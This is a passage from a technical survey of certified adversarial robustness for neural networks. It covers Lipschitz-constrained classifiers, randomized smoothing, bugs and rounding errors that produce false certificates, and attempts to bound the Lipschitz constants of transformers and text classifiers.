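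*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) found that Lipschitz networks tended to underfit, and that adding large orthogonalised dense layers at the end of the network helped. LipNeXt is large enough to overfit on CIFAR-10. Without generated images, increasing its size from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Even larger networks had higher ordinary accuracy but lower certified accuracy.

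Generated images removed that problem, but doubling the network from 256 to 512 million parameters still raised certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 by only 0.9 points, compared with 4.5 points for ordinary accuracy.

### ImageNet and the effect of size

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the two radii, because a network trained for large margins gives up more ordinary accuracy.

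| Network | Parameters | Trained for 36/255: ordinary | Trained for 36/255: certified | Trained for 1: ordinary | Trained for 1: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, generated images added | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
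| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8 points higher than LiResNet's. At 36/255, it is only half a point higher than that of a BRONet with less than a twentieth of the parameters, although that BRONet was trained with generated images and LipNeXt was not.

Lipschitz networks are much less accurate than ordinary classifiers on unperturbed images. According to *VanillaBench*, the median ImageNet classifier on a public leaderboard classifies 82.6% of images correctly, and the best classifies 91.0% correctly. The two LipNeXt networks with two billion parameters are about 26 and 42 points below the median.

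To measure the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 of the ImageNet classes and certified it at a radius of 1. With the depth fixed at 32 layers, they varied the width:

| Width | Approximate parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

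Each fourfold increase in parameters added three to four points. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, but was no higher with 128 (26.8%). Among networks with a billion parameters, the one with 32 layers did best, but those with 8 to 128 layers were all within 1.4 points of it.

The gains have not levelled off, but they require much larger networks. If each further quadrupling in size added 3.5 points, certifying half of the images from these 400 classes would take nearly six more quadruplings, giving a network of almost three trillion parameters. More data or a better design might change that rate.

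### Loose proofs or weak networks?

An image without a certificate may still be safe, and attacking a certified network shows how often that could be the case. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, ran AutoAttack on their SLL networks, which combine AOL's rescaling with residual layers. Subtracting the certified figures from the attack results for their largest CIFAR-10 network divides the test images into four groups:

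| ℓ2 radius | Certified | Neither certified nor fooled | Fooled by AutoAttack | Misclassified without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 65.8% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 26.7% |
| 72/255 | 58.4% | 7.0% | 7.9% | 26.7% |
| 108/255 | 51.3% | 8.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 12.1% | 33.9% | 26.7% |

Better proofs could at most certify all the undecided images. At a radius of 36/255, that would raise certified accuracy from 65.8% to 70.3%, while the network misclassifies 26.7% of images even without an attack. At a radius of 1, AutoAttack fools almost three times as many images as are left undecided. The network therefore falls short mainly because it lacks accuracy and robustness, not because the proofs are loose. The undecided share may even overstate how loose the proofs are, since a stronger attack could fool some of those images.

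Hu and colleagues list lower certified accuracies for the same network, at 64.8%, 55.7% and 47.1% for the three smaller radii. The undecided group would then grow to 5.5%, 9.7% and 13.1%. Araujo and colleagues thank Kai Hu for pointing out a problem in an earlier implementation, which may explain the discrepancy. Either way, the undecided group is much smaller than the group of ordinary errors.

The gap between certified robustness and robustness measured under attack also seems to widen with the perturbation radius in Lipschitz networks for segmentation, which label every pixel of an image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports this for photographs of pets, using the most damaging of three attacks for each image.

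Bounding the local Lipschitz constant around each image can tighten a certificate, but it takes much more computation. Araujo and colleagues compared their largest SLL network with an earlier network that uses local bounds, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images derived from ImageNet. Certifying the validation images took 41 minutes with local bounds and 8 seconds with SLL. At 36/255, the network with local bounds certified 23.4% of the images and the SLL network certified 23.2%. At 108/255, the shares were 6.1% and 12.0%. The networks also differ in design and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the local bounds.

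### Adversarial training, without proof

Adversarially trained networks have no certificates, but they withstand known attacks much larger than the changes Lipschitz networks can certify. In May 2026, the best models in the RobustBench collection maintained by Croce and colleagues had these accuracies:

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
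| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The fairest comparison is on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm. The best adversarially trained model keeps 85.0% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). Hu and colleagues report no attacks on LipNeXt, so the reason for the 29-point gap is uncertain. For SLL, 9% to 13% of images are neither certified nor successfully attacked. If LipNeXt's share is similar at 108/255, loose proofs explain less than half of the gap, and LipNeXt is easier to fool than the adversarially trained model.

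Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, but on ImageNet it does so by less than Lipschitz networks do. *VanillaBench* compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models were less accurate by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ setting, 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 setting, and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

The leading ℓ∞ model for CIFAR-10 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether more computation alone would solve the problem. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the formula

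loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. In their formula, B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble CIFAR-10.

According to the fitted formula, the previous record-holder was too large for its amount of training data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the earlier network, which had 267 million parameters. A larger training run then set the record of 73.7%.

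The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect training data. The record network took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, roughly a billion times as many. The estimate extrapolates far beyond their experiments and assumes current training methods.

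Part of the remaining error comes from invalid images in the test. Three members of the team correctly labelled, on average, about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong. If the 7,371 images that the network got right are also counted as correct for people, they score 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something that looked like another class. Without these images, the network scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%.

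These percentages are rough because there were only three participants, all from the team. But they suggest that a budget of 8/255 can sometimes change what an image shows, although Croce and colleagues tried to choose a budget that would not. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes differ by at least 54 brightness levels in some pixel value. If a change of eight levels can make people see another class, the classes are closer together than those sampled images are.

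The record has stood for two years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first. *VanillaBench* puts another 2024 model, MeanSparse, ahead with 75.3%, but the RobustBench collection lists it at 73.1%, probably because RobustBench records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also guarantees robustness, for any base classifier. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and chooses the most common label. Brau and colleagues point out that this procedure also enforces a Lipschitz bound, through the noise instead of the layers.

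Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy of image x the label c, when the noise has standard deviation σ. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and φ for its density (the bell curve). The smoothed classifier's score for class c is Φ⁻¹(p), which is 0 when p = 50% and 1.28 when p = 90%. The bound on its slope follows in three steps:

1. If x moves in a direction u of length 1, p changes at the rate (average of u·z over all noise, counting only noise that produces the label c)/σ, where z is the noise divided by σ.
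2. For a given p, this rate is highest when the base classifier gives the label c exactly where u·z is largest, which means on one side of a flat boundary. The rate is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.
3. The function Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) at p. Multiplying the two slopes cancels φ, so the score can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

The base classifier can be as steep as it likes, or even discontinuous, and each score still has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Now let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the most likely class and the runner-up. Over a distance r, the top score falls by at most r/σ and the other rises by at most r/σ, so

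certified radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This is the radius that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. In the notation used earlier, it is M/(2L), with L = 1/σ. The denominator is 2L instead of √2 L because the bound applies to each score separately. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. With only two classes, the formula gives the distance to a flat boundary that would produce the same error rate under noise. Ford and colleagues used the same distance earlier, but they had to assume a flat boundary, whereas smoothing makes a flat boundary the worst case.

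More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant but makes the images harder to classify. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reduced this problem by removing the noise with a diffusion model before passing the image to a large pretrained classifier. They certified about 71% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 54% at a radius of 1, more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4%. Smoothing has an advantage here because it can use the most accurate classifiers available, while a Lipschitz network has to be trained under its constraint.

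Smoothing's guarantee is probabilistic because a computer can only estimate p_A from a sample. Hu and colleagues say that certifying an image usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, with up to a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Most researchers therefore test smoothing on no more than 1,000 images. A Lipschitz network needs one run per image, and its certificate has no sampling error.

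The sample size also limits the certified radius. Even if all n noisy copies get the same label, this shows only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n), at 99.9% confidence. The radius therefore cannot exceed 2.46σ with 1,000 copies or 3.81σ with 100,000, so a hundred times the computation raises the limit by just over half.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. It reports certifying 76.1% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 3 (the ℓ1 norm sums the absolute changes to all values), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. However, a network can deviate from its linear approximation, so the reliability of these figures depends on how well the method controls that error.

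Smoothing and Lipschitz layers can also be combined. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applied smoothing to a LiResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The standard smoothing certificates fell well short of the network's accuracy under PGD, and accounting for the network's own Lipschitz constant narrowed the gap. The result is an estimate, not a guarantee, and the attack targeted the unsmoothed network.

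### Lipschitz networks for ℓ∞ budgets

Because ℓ2 certificates fall so far short of the standard ℓ∞ budgets, some researchers have built networks that limit the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm directly. In an ℓ∞-distance network, each unit stores a vector w and computes

‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between any input value and the corresponding stored value, plus a constant. By the triangle inequality, changing every input by at most ε changes this output by at most ε. Every layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, whatever the stored values are, and the certified radius is half the score margin.

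These networks are hard to train because each unit's output depends on only one of its inputs at a time, so the gradient adjusts only the value stored for that input. Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced the design in 2021 and improved the training a year later, raising certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.3% to 40.1% for perturbations of up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained network has 73.7% accuracy under attack at the same perturbation budget.

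## How can a robustness certificate mislead?

A robustness certificate can be wrong even if the theorem behind it is correct, because the program that computes it may have a bug. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier for GloRo networks in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code. While writing it, they found three faults in the code that GloRo's inventors had published, each of which an attacker could exploit.

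### A fragile model with excellent certificates

To demonstrate the most damaging fault, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. These changes cancel in a ReLU network, so the true Lipschitz constant stays practically the same, but the GloRo code reported a tiny one. It counted 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly labelled and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Within that radius, they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images.

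The error came from a safeguard against dividing by zero. GloRo estimates a layer's spectral norm by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by W and then Wᵀ, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. To rescale the vector, the code divided it by its length plus 10⁻⁹. This is harmless at ordinary lengths. But if a layer consists of a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the two multiplications leave a vector of length 10⁻¹⁰, and dividing by 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹ gives a length of 0.09 instead of 1. The vector shrinks further every round, and the estimated norm ends up 6% too low. The error grows as the weights get smaller. The code uses a different formula for the last layer, so nothing offset the error.

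The second fault was that the code certified the prediction at every radius when all the scores were equal, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks. The third fault affects networks with weights near 10⁻³⁸, for which rounding can make the computed Lipschitz constant zero.

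These faults mainly help someone who supplies a doctored model or input. On three networks trained with the standard GloRo method, the verified certifier and the original code differed by at most 0.3 percentage points in the share of test images they certified.

### Bounding a norm from below and from above

Even when implemented correctly, power iteration can underestimate the spectral norm of W if it stops early. Its estimate is the factor by which W stretches one particular vector, and no vector is stretched by more than the spectral norm. The certified radius has the Lipschitz constant in its denominator, so an underestimate makes the radius too large.

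*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) presents Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never below the largest one. Replacing W with WᵀW squares every singular value, which increases the largest relative to the others. After n such steps, taking the square root of the Frobenius norm n times gives a closer upper bound on the original spectral norm.

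A diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2 has a spectral norm of 3. If power iteration starts from the vector (1, 3), one round turns it into (9, 12), which has length 15. The matrix maps that vector to (27, 24), which has length 36.1, so the estimate of the norm is 36.1/15 = 2.408. One Gram step on the original matrix instead gives a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 4. Its Frobenius norm is √97 = 9.85, and the square root of that is 3.138.

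| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.121 | 3.606 |
| 1 | 2.408 | 3.138 |
| 2 | 2.775 | 3.014 |
| 3 | 2.945 | 3.0003 |

Stopping after one round of power iteration would make the certified radius 25% too large. In a network with ten such layers, the layer-product bound would be too small by a factor of nine. Gram iteration stopped at the same point gives a radius about 4% too small per layer, so the certificate is weaker than it could be but still valid. Power iteration started from (0, 1) would keep returning the wrong value, 2, however many rounds it ran, although a random starting vector makes this unlikely.

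In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration converged to the limit of the computer's precision in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram round takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices. Tobler and colleagues ran Gram iteration in exact fractions, which took 17 minutes for their MNIST network and 19 hours for their CIFAR-10 network. Murray later ran it in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, adding a proven allowance for rounding errors, and needed 19.5 seconds for the same CIFAR-10 network.

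### Rounding in the network itself

A certificate computed in exact fractions can still mislead, because it describes a network with exact arithmetic, and real networks round. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example: 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. The order of operations matters too. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a varying order, so one network can give different outputs on different machines, or even on the same one. Szász and colleagues used such sums as a hidden switch to build networks that behave differently depending on where they run, and every verifier they tested missed the switch.

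Rounding can also invalidate certificates for untampered models. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples just inside the certified radius, sometimes by a margin visible only in the thirteenth decimal place. They succeeded in up to 23% of cases against a linear MNIST classifier and up to 15% against a neural network. The rates were lower, but not zero, when they also accounted for rounding in the measured size of the change. Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error depends on the model and the data. Some attacks worked even after a reduction of 0.1. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

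Murray attacked the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had certified. On the unmodified 32-bit networks, he found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He found none among the certified test images at the standard radii of 0.14 to 0.3.

Murray then added a million to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and constants added to a layer don't affect its Lipschitz constant. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.06 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the scores. The network was still 98.3% accurate, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, he found an image within that radius that the network labelled differently. Similar tampering produced 204 false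 certificates for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10.

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because a rounded function has jumps and therefore no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the exact network's constant and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius. This lowers the share of images both correctly classified and certified from 95.4% to 95.2% on MNIST and from 36.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10. Using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network raises the CIFAR-10 share to 27.5%.

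Murray's method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a concern for LipNeXt, which relies on low precision to reach its size. Brau and colleagues note that the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. But Murray's method covers only fully connected networks, and the false certificates he found in 16-bit versions of the three networks had radii below 0.01. LipNeXt's certificates may well hold in practice, but nobody seems to have proved that they remain valid despite rounding errors.

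### Stable predictions can be wrong

Even a correctly computed certificate shows only that a label is stable, not that it is right. Tobler and colleagues certified 46.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 0.141, but only 36.0% of the test images were both certified and correctly classified. More than a fifth of the certificates were therefore for wrong labels. Certified robust accuracy excludes these cases, but the user of a deployed system sees the certificate without knowing the true label.

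A certificate also covers only changes up to its radius in its own norm, and many harmless-looking changes are far larger than that:

- Moving a white stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall sideways by one pixel changes 40 values from black to white or back, an ℓ2 length of √40, or 6.3.
- A white 5 × 5 patch on a black part of a colour photograph has length √75, or 8.7.
- Brightening half of a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the full range, as a changed background might, has length 3.9.

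Certificates for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 usually cover perturbations with a maximum length of 0.14 to 0.42. They don't show whether a network also resists shifts, rotations, patches or new backgrounds.

### Too much stability

A classifier that gives every image the same label has an unlimited certified radius at every input, but it is useless. Less extreme classifiers can also have large certified radii because they ignore changes that should alter the label.

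Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much an image can change without affecting an ordinary network's class scores. They built a network that can be run backwards and that outputs both class scores and other values not used for classification. They combined the scores from one image with the other values from a second image, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. This worked on MNIST and ImageNet, and a gradient-based version worked on a conventional 152-layer network. The changes to the images were large, though, so no certificate would have covered them.

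In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) tested whether small changes could do the same. They started from an MNIST digit and looked for the most similar training image of another digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. They then moved the first image towards the second within a fixed limit. People saw a different digit in 55% of the resulting images when the attack altered a limited number of pixels (26 of 784 on average), and in 21% when it could change every pixel by up to 0.3. When the second attack did change the digit people saw, the labels from networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes matched people's less than 5% of the time.

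*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% on MNIST for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4. Within that limit, an automated method changed the digit people saw in 37% of attempts, and changes made by hand did so in 88%. The network agreed with people on 60% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones. People still saw the original digit in similar shares of the images (63% and 12%), so the network had apparently kept its original answer nearly every time, which the usual measure counts as a success.

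The budget was too large for the task. Yang and colleagues found that the closest two MNIST images from different classes are 0.737 apart, so regions of radius 0.4 around them overlap, and no classifier can certify both images with their correct labels. A smaller radius doesn't fully solve the problem, because pixel distance is a poor measure of meaning. A change that turns a 3 into a 5 can be smaller than one that only thickens the stroke. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance under which images of the same class are always closer than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task, since a nearest-neighbour rule using that distance would make no mistakes.

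The radii certified for ImageNet networks are probably still too small to include images whose true class has changed. Tramèr and colleagues used a change of ℓ2 length 19 to replace a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while the largest radius commonly tested is 1. Subtler changes of meaning may need a smaller perturbation. On CIFAR-10, however, Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked images that looked like another class within the standard ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

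### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet provide security. An incoming image may already be an adversarial example and still have a certificate. In their view, the only information a user can reliably act on is the absence of a certificate. They worry that the word "guarantee" will persuade people to drop other protections, and they call the likely result "security theater". They also warn that certificates help attackers by revealing how far they must move an image before an attack can work, so they would show certificates only to trusted users.

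The case for certificates is that, within their stated terms, they end the cycle in which new attacks break new defences. Adaptive attacks broke all 13 defences in Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 survey, but no attack can defeat a valid proof within its stated radius. The false certificates described above came from faulty code, tampered weights or rounding, and better engineering can remove all three causes.

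A certificate also provides more information about an incoming image than Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most 0.2, and the incoming image has a valid certificate of radius 0.2. The original must lie within the certified region, so the model gives both images the same label and any attack has failed. An adversarial example can have a certificate only if the attacker moved the image further than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker with a known limit. Their stronger objection is that real attackers need not respect a limit, and can switch to another norm or rotate the image.

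Keeping certificates secret would do little to stop an attacker who has the network's weights, since that attacker can compute the certificates. The engineering proposals are more persuasive. Cullen and colleagues want researchers to test certificates on data closer to real uses, compare their memory and computing needs, and build shared code that outsiders can audit. They cite OpenDP, which provides such code for differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data. Tobler and colleagues found the faults in GloRo's code through this kind of audit.

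## Does the Lipschitz account extend to transformers and language models?

The image networks with the best certificates do not use attention, the operation that lets a transformer relate the parts of its input to one another. Nearly all language models and many image models are transformers, so the Lipschitz account must cover attention to explain much about current AI systems.

### Attention multiplies its input by itself

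A transformer turns its input into a sequence of vectors called tokens, which represent pieces of text or patches of an image. Self-attention multiplies every token by a "value" matrix, then replaces each token with a weighted average of the results. To find the weights for one token, it computes a query from that token and a key from every token, and takes the dot product of the query with each key. The softmax function exponentiates these dot products and divides each result by their total, so that the weights add up to 1.

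An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, whereas attention computes its weights from the input. The slope of attention can therefore grow as the input grows, as the slope of x² does. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant for this reason.

Their proof looks at a token equal to zero. Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, s and −s, and the score of a pair is simply their product. The first token's scores are all zero, so each token gets a weight of 1/3 and the output is their average, 0. If the first token moves slightly, its output changes at the rate

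variance of the tokens + 1/3 = 2s²/3 + 1/3.

This slope is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it grows without limit as s increases. With s = 100, raising the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57.5, because softmax then puts two thirds of the weight on the token at 100.

### Slopes on bounded inputs

But real inputs are bounded. Pixel values have a fixed range, a vocabulary is finite, and most transformers normalise each token's vector before attention, which keeps the vector's length below some radius R. The slope of attention is continuous, so it has a maximum within a bounded region, and attention therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant there.

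Normalisation can itself amplify small changes in its input. The usual method, LayerNorm, divides a token's entries by their standard deviation, and Brau and colleagues note that its gain grows without limit as the entries become equal. Software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but if that constant is 10⁻⁶, LayerNorm can still enlarge a change up to a thousandfold.

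Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for n tokens of length at most R, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of an attention layer is at most

√3 ‖V‖ × √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where V is the value matrix and A combines the query and key matrices. The bound grows with the square root of the sequence length and roughly with the square of R.

To see where √n comes from, suppose every token puts nearly all its attention weight on the same token, and V leaves tokens unchanged. Moving that token by a distance δ moves each of the n outputs by about δ, so the output as a whole moves by about √n δ. The slope is therefore about √n, which is 10 for 100 tokens and 100 for 10,000. For a sequence of identical tokens, the slope is 1 at any length.

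Castin and colleagues also measured slopes in BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT, the slope grew roughly with n^(1/4), so going from 2 to 100 tokens raised it about 2.7-fold, compared with sevenfold for √n growth. Artificial inputs reached the √n rate, but these were vectors fed straight into a layer, and real text may never produce them. In the trained GPT-2, the slope could grow faster than √n, apparently because the vectors representing the tokens became larger in longer passages. All these measurements are for single attention layers, so they don't show how far a whole model's output can move.

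### Replacing the dot product

Kim and colleagues proposed scoring each pair of tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key, so tokens whose keys are far from the query get almost no weight. In the three-token example with s = 10, the slope falls from 67 to about 1. This L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant even on unbounded inputs if queries and keys use the same matrix. However, the proven ℓ2 bound still grows slightly faster than √n.

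L2 attention performed about as well as ordinary attention in a test on predicting text one character at a time. With a fixed learning rate, the best transformer with ordinary attention had a test loss of 1.017, and the best with L2 attention had 1.008. Dividing each L2 attention layer by its bound, which makes it 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, gave 1.029. But both L2 versions needed more layers to reach these losses. With two layers, the loss was 1.061 for ordinary attention, 1.168 for L2 attention and 1.246 for the 1-Lipschitz version. Transformers with ordinary attention failed to train with more than ten layers in this setting, while both L2 versions trained stably with 18.

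*LipsFormer* (2023) instead compares only the directions of queries and keys, so larger inputs don't produce larger scores. It also replaces LayerNorm with a step that only subtracts the average, and shrinks what each block adds to its input. With N blocks, each scaled by 1/N and with a Lipschitz constant of at most κ before scaling, the constant of the whole network is at most

(1 + κ/N)^N ≤ e^κ.

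This bound grows very fast with κ, though not with depth. It is 2.7 for κ = 1, about 22,000 for κ = 10 and about 10¹³⁰ for κ = 300. LipsFormer does not constrain the weights during training, so nothing keeps κ small.

### Language models with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) constrained the weights throughout training. They removed LayerNorm, used weighted averages in the residual connections, divided the attention scores by a larger number than usual, and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They measured a change by its root mean square size at the token it altered most.

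A small model with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare text, with a lower loss than a published baseline that may have been poorly tuned. Results were much worse for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text:

| Model | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy at predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Newhouse and colleagues, tightest limits | 10 | 21.2% |
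| Newhouse and colleagues, looser limits | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Newhouse and colleagues, loosest limits | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% |

The model with the loosest limits matched the ordinary one only after training on four times as much text. Its Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless for certification, but its true constant is probably far lower. On one large batch of text, this model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. This suggests that the model operates far from the worst case the bound allows, although small activations don't guarantee low sensitivity to input changes.

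Newhouse and colleagues tested resistance to attack only on a small fully connected network for CIFAR-10. Fooling this network, which had a Lipschitz bound of 15, took larger input changes than fooling an equally accurate network with a bound of 7,619. Whether their language models are also harder to fool remains untested.

### Certified vision transformers

In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) compared the certified accuracy of image classifiers at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. CertViT, an earlier vision transformer with L2 attention, labelled 75.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but certified only 33.1%. On Tiny ImageNet it certified 2.3%. LipShiFT certified 63.2% on CIFAR-10 and 28.1% on Tiny ImageNet, but it replaces attention with shifts, as LipNeXt later did. With generated training images, LipShiFT certified 65.2% on CIFAR-10, while a residual convolutional network with the same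 number of parameters certified 78.1%.

LipShiFT, by Menon and colleagues, may report certified robustness figures that are too high. The paper reduces its Lipschitz bound to account for dropout during training. This is valid only if the trained network scales down its activations by the same factor when it is used, and common software does not do that.

A theoretical result from February 2026 gives some hope for attention itself. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, subtract the attention output from the token, with the same matrix A in the scores and the values:

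x → x − η × (weighted average of Ay over all tokens y).

This is a step of gradient descent on a convex function, the idea behind the convex potential layer. If η is at most 2 divided by the largest ‖Ay‖², the step never moves two values of x further apart. Transformers built this way can provably approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in x and has a finite Lipschitz constant for changes in the other tokens.

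The limit of 1 applies only when x changes and the other tokens stay fixed. An attacker who alters a whole image changes all the tokens, and the theorem then guarantees only some finite constant, which depends on the depth and the range of inputs. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models, and considered Lipschitz transformers more useful for stable training than for certification. Randomized smoothing can still certify a transformer, since it works with any classifier.

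### What counts as a small change to text

Letters and words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. In Newhouse and colleagues' models, each word's vector has a root mean square size of at most 1, so swapping one word for another can change the vector by up to 2. Even a Lipschitz bound of 10 then allows the output scores to change by up to 20 on the same scale.

A more natural measure for text is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) calculates Lipschitz constants for text classifiers under this distance. The classifiers turn each character into a vector, apply convolutions, sum the results over all positions and compute the class scores.

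Inside the network, they use a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and replacing it costs the distance between the old and new vectors. One character edit therefore costs at most the greatest length of any character's vector or the greatest distance between two of them. Multiplying this by the constants of the later layers gives G, the most that one edit can change the gap between two class scores. The classifier then resists at least

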